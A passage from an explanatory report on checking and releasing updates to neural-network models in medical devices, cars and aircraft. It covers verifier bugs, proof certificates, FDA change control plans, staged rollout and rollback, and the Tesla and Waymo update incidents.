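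The errors were confined to a few types of network. Those in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both used. An average-pooling layer averages small patches of an image, and the library handled every such layer as if it moved by exactly the width of a patch. The developers have since fixed this. Two verifiers can therefore agree and both be wrong, so checking a result with a second verifier is much more useful if it shares no code with the first.

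Competition results show that the problem persists. In 2026, eight of 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Some false proofs may also go unnoticed. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, which the organisers later found to be unsound. In 2026, the program that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision transformer benchmark, while the overall winner proved 123. The 200 results may well be correct, but they were scored as correct only because nobody found a counterexample, which does not confirm them.

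### Certificates for a small checker

Proving a whole verifier correct would resolve the problem, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature one. Researchers have proved parts of verifiers correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of one verifier that divides up the set of inputs, but not for the interchangeable routines that examine each piece.

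A more practical approach is to have the verifier output a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Suppose the two-weight network must output at most 7 for x between 0 and 3. A violation would need a first-layer value h and an output y with

h ≤ 3, y ≤ 2h and y ≥ 7.

Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives y ≤ 6, which contradicts the third. The certificate is the list of multipliers 2, 1 and 1. The checker only multiplies and adds, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing them as exact fractions, so that the checker does no rounding. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the system of inequalities.

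A branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for every final case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover all inputs. The proof files can become extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unneeded steps. The method reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

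The checker must also be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, although researchers have also built a checker that has been proved correct. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition, so a maker may have to choose a verifier partly for its ability to produce them. A certificate about exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed model.

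### Tying the proof to one file

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can tie a proof to a particular model file. The device can recompute the fingerprint before loading the model and refuse a file that doesn't match. This check takes little time. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

The fingerprint must be computed from the final file, after compression and conversion, and the verifier must have examined that file or an exact equivalent. Saving the same weights in another format changes the fingerprint, so engineers have to either show that the two files are equivalent or repeat the proof on the new one. If the device converts the model again during installation, the fingerprint of the delivered file does not identify the model that runs.

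It also doesn't cover the software that runs the model. A counterexample very close to the boundary might disappear with a different library or version, so the 2026 competition checked every counterexample with the same version of the same library.

### The proof record

The next update can reuse a proof only if the engineers can tell exactly what it covered. "Approving, releasing and withdrawing an update" deals with the documents that regulators require. For the engineers, the record should contain:

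- the fingerprints of the final model file, the preparation code and any unverified layers;
- each requirement in a machine-readable format, with its set of inputs and their units;
- the part of the network that the proof covers, and the ranges that a monitor must check during use;
- the chip, library version, number format and number of inputs processed together, with the allowance for rounding;
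- the verifier's version, settings and running time, and its answer for every requirement, including "unknown";
- the certificate and the checker that accepted it, or the tests used to look for bugs in the verifier;
- the layer limits, Lipschitz constants, case splits and safe regions that the next proof could reuse.

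## Approving, releasing and withdrawing an update

Whether engineers may release a new version depends on the law, even if they have a complete proof record for it. The authorities covered here require tests, documents and a controlled process. None requires a mathematical proof about a model, although aviation authorities let a maker use proofs in place of some tests.

### Medical devices in the United States

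In the United States, a maker who changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. For a model retrained every few months, that would mean an application for each version. A law of December 2022 offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits this plan with the device, stating which changes it may make later and how it will check each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

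The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same three parts in the new version. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is, and a maker who departs from it is generally selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

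The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on more data of the same type may qualify, as may accepting images from another make of scanner. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's original intended use.

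The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception needs a limit, because every repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass.

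The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This gives more protection against bio-creep than either comparison alone, but small losses can still add up until all the improvements since the original are gone. A maker can prevent this by also comparing each update with the best version so far.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For example, a plan might allow images from a new scanner and a new way of cropping images. Each change could pass its own test, but together they could fail if the new scanner places part of the lung near the edge of the image and the new cropping method cuts it off.

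The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained version that meets both conditions needs no new application. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to be able to predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

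Another rule limits gradual decline from one product to the next. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan for later changes, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

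### What Apple's plan allows

Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature analyses pulse data from a watch and notifies the wearer if the pattern suggests atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K231173*, the FDA cleared it on 21 July 2023, three months after receiving the application. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, reports that the feature was identical to its predecessor except for the new change control plan, so Apple was applying only for permission to make later changes.

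Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the plan lists software modifications that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, along with a protocol for testing them. Apple trains, tunes and locks each new version before release, so the algorithm doesn't keep learning during use. Apple tells users about changes through updated instructions. The intended use must stay the same, so the plan wouldn't allow Apple to turn this screening feature into a diagnostic test.

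A person quoted by Citeline said that public information about such plans was limited, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the tests are.

Apple's "region" is a list of permitted changes, whereas the safe regions described earlier are sets of parameter values. A maker could combine the two by including a certified box of weights in its plan as a limit on retraining. The FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates, and a device could check exactly whether new weights lie inside the box before installing them.

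### International and British proposals

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a common description of these plans, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, on 6 August 2026. It has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance, under slightly different names. It states that a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the product's whole life.

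The forum wants pass marks to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". A rule that accepts any gain on validation data would not meet this standard. The forum also wants makers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes and to confirm that the evidence still supports the intended use.

The document creates no legal requirements, and some countries don't accept such plans. Others may not allow versions adapted to a single hospital. A maker who sells the same model in several countries may therefore be able to update it in one while waiting for approval in another, and would have to support both versions in the meantime. Preparing a plan can also delay a product's launch. To avoid this, the forum suggests that makers submit the plan with their first application for a change.

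The UK is reconsidering its rules for AI in healthcare. On 10 September 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published a national commission's recommendations for a future framework. They do not change what a maker must do now. The first chapter of MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) concerns "proportionate lifecycle regulation", and the others cover responsibility across the health system and public trust. The commission's chairs report that people want accountability to remain clear and their concerns to be acted on.

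### Cars, aircraft and the EU AI Act

The main international rule on updating vehicle software is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified system for identifying software versions and checking whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the approval authority. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. That requirement doesn't cover a new model that installs correctly but drives worse.

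In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal authority approves an update before release, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. A carmaker that identifies a safety defect must report it within five working days and remedy it.

Aviation authorities are stricter. Under both US and European rules, a change to a certified aircraft design needs approval, and changes with an appreciable effect on airworthiness receive more scrutiny. Proofs also have the clearest role in aviation. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, explains how a maker can use formal proofs in place of some tests. However, it was written for conventional software, in which engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. Nobody can trace requirements to the weights of a neural network in this way. The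 European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach, but for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree to the planned changes. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not require formal proof.

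The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules and August 2027 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check which date applies.

### Releasing in stages

A maker with permission to release an update doesn't have to give it to everyone at once. Many makers begin with a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one but nobody acts on its outputs. This can reveal problems that stored test cases miss, such as a sensor driver that reports the wrong units. Experts can then examine the cases where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 20,000 scans, there are 200 cases to examine.

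A silent trial works less well for a controller. Suppose the old version of a car's software swerves around an obstacle and the new one would have braked. The recording shows only what happened after the swerve, so engineers need a simulator to estimate the result of braking. A silent trial also can't show how doctors will respond to an updated medical model's warnings.

The maker can then give the update to a small share of users. Suppose a product handles 100,000 cases a day and the update adds one serious error per 10,000 cases. If it takes a week to notice and understand the problem, a full release causes about 70 errors, while a release to 1% of users causes fewer than one. The problem takes longer to detect in the smaller release. At 1,000 cases a day, the maker has to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

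The users who receive the update first should resemble the rest. If all the first cars are in Arizona, the trial will provide little evidence of how the update performs in snow. Choosing the first users at random also lets the maker compare them fairly with users who don't have the update yet. Drift affects both groups equally, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the update.

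The maker should decide in advance what will stop the release. Suppose the old version makes errors on 2% of cases, and the maker will stop the release if the new version makes 20 errors in its first 500 cases. If the new version's error rate is also 2%, the chance of stopping it by mistake is about 0.3%. If its error rate is 5%, the chance of stopping it is about 87%. The maker can check the error count after every case without raising the chance of a mistaken stop, because the count never falls. If an error could kill someone, the maker may prefer to stop the release at the first one. Once the release is complete, the maker uses drift monitors to watch for problems.

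### When going back is unsafe

The usual response to a bad update is a rollback, which means returning to the previous version. The FDA asks makers whether their plans include criteria for rolling back. The maker has to keep the old model together with the software that prepared its inputs, because running the old model with a new sensor driver, for example, creates an untested combination. The maker should also rehearse the rollback before it is needed.

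Returning to an earlier version can also reopen a vulnerability. Suppose an update to a malware filter catches disguised malware that makes up 4% of traffic, but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless files. Going back would stop those false alarms but let the disguised malware in again, and attackers could send more of it once they noticed. They might even provoke the return by sending files they know the new version will get wrong. For this reason, many devices block the installation of any version older than the latest security fix.

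Drift causes a similar problem. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the old model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. An update raises it to 85% but misses a type of tumour that the old model found. Restoring the old model would detect those tumours again but miss a larger number of others.

When neither version is acceptable, the maker can restrict the product to conditions in which one of them is safe, or have people handle the affected cases. If the two versions fail on different inputs and a simple rule can tell those inputs apart, the maker can also run both and use each where it works, but the combination is a new system that needs its own check.

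### The urgent patch

When an attack is already under way, waiting for a full check is also risky. A rough comparison of expected harm can show which risk is larger. Suppose the weakness causes 0.2 serious errors a day and a full check of the patch takes 30 days. The patch has a 30% chance of containing a regression, which would cause one serious error a day and take 10 days to notice. The full check would reduce that chance to 5%. Withdrawing the product would leave some patients unscreened, a harm equivalent to 0.1 serious errors a day.

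| Decision | Harm during the check | Expected harm from a regression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version until the check is complete | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Release the patch now | 0 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 3.0 |
| Withdraw the product until the check is complete | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 3.5 |

Releasing the patch now is slightly better than withdrawing the product, and both are much better than leaving the old version in use while waiting. But the ranking is sensitive to the numbers. If a regression would take 20 days to notice, the loss from immediate release is 6 and the loss from withdrawal is only 4. The calculation also assumes that the patch works. If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and the maker would need 30 days to find out, the loss from immediate release rises by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which also makes withdrawal the better choice.

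Speeding up the check can matter more than which of these options is chosen. If reusing an old proof and a prepared test set cut the check from 30 days to three, the expected loss would be 0.8 for withdrawal and 1.1 for waiting, compared with 3.0 for immediate release. A safe region computed in advance could remove the risk to the requirement it protects, provided the patch falls inside that region.

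The probabilities are guesses, so the maker should try several values and see whether the decision changes. The harm from the weakness may grow during a staged release, because attackers can find it by comparing the patched and unpatched versions. The maker should therefore give the patch first to the users most exposed to attack.

The law may also restrict the choice. The FDA generally does not need to review changes made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity. But retraining a model to resist an attack can also change its answers for ordinary patients, so it is hard to argue that this exception applies. A maker can prepare with a change control plan that covers retraining on newly found failures and specifies the tests in advance.

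### Two updates that went wrong

In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to a limited group of owners. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA, a communication fault between two chips could make the neural networks that process video run less consistently than expected. The networks could then misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Owners reported the problem within a day. Tesla stopped distributing the update, returned cars to the earlier version and released a corrected update two days after the first.

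The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes. The limited release kept the number of affected cars small, and returning to the previous version was reasonable because the update had introduced the fault. A proof about the networks' weights would not have revealed the fault, since it lay in how the chips ran the networks.

In the second case, reverting to the previous version would not have helped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo, whose cars rely heavily on learned models, updated its software in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 similar violations since the start of the school year. It reported that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had made changes to fix the problem. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but violations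 in Austin continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

The earlier software had the same fault, so Waymo had no safe version to restore. The school district had asked the company to stop driving near schools as children arrived and left, until it could show that the cars would obey the law. Doing so would have removed most of the danger while keeping the service running in the rest of the city.
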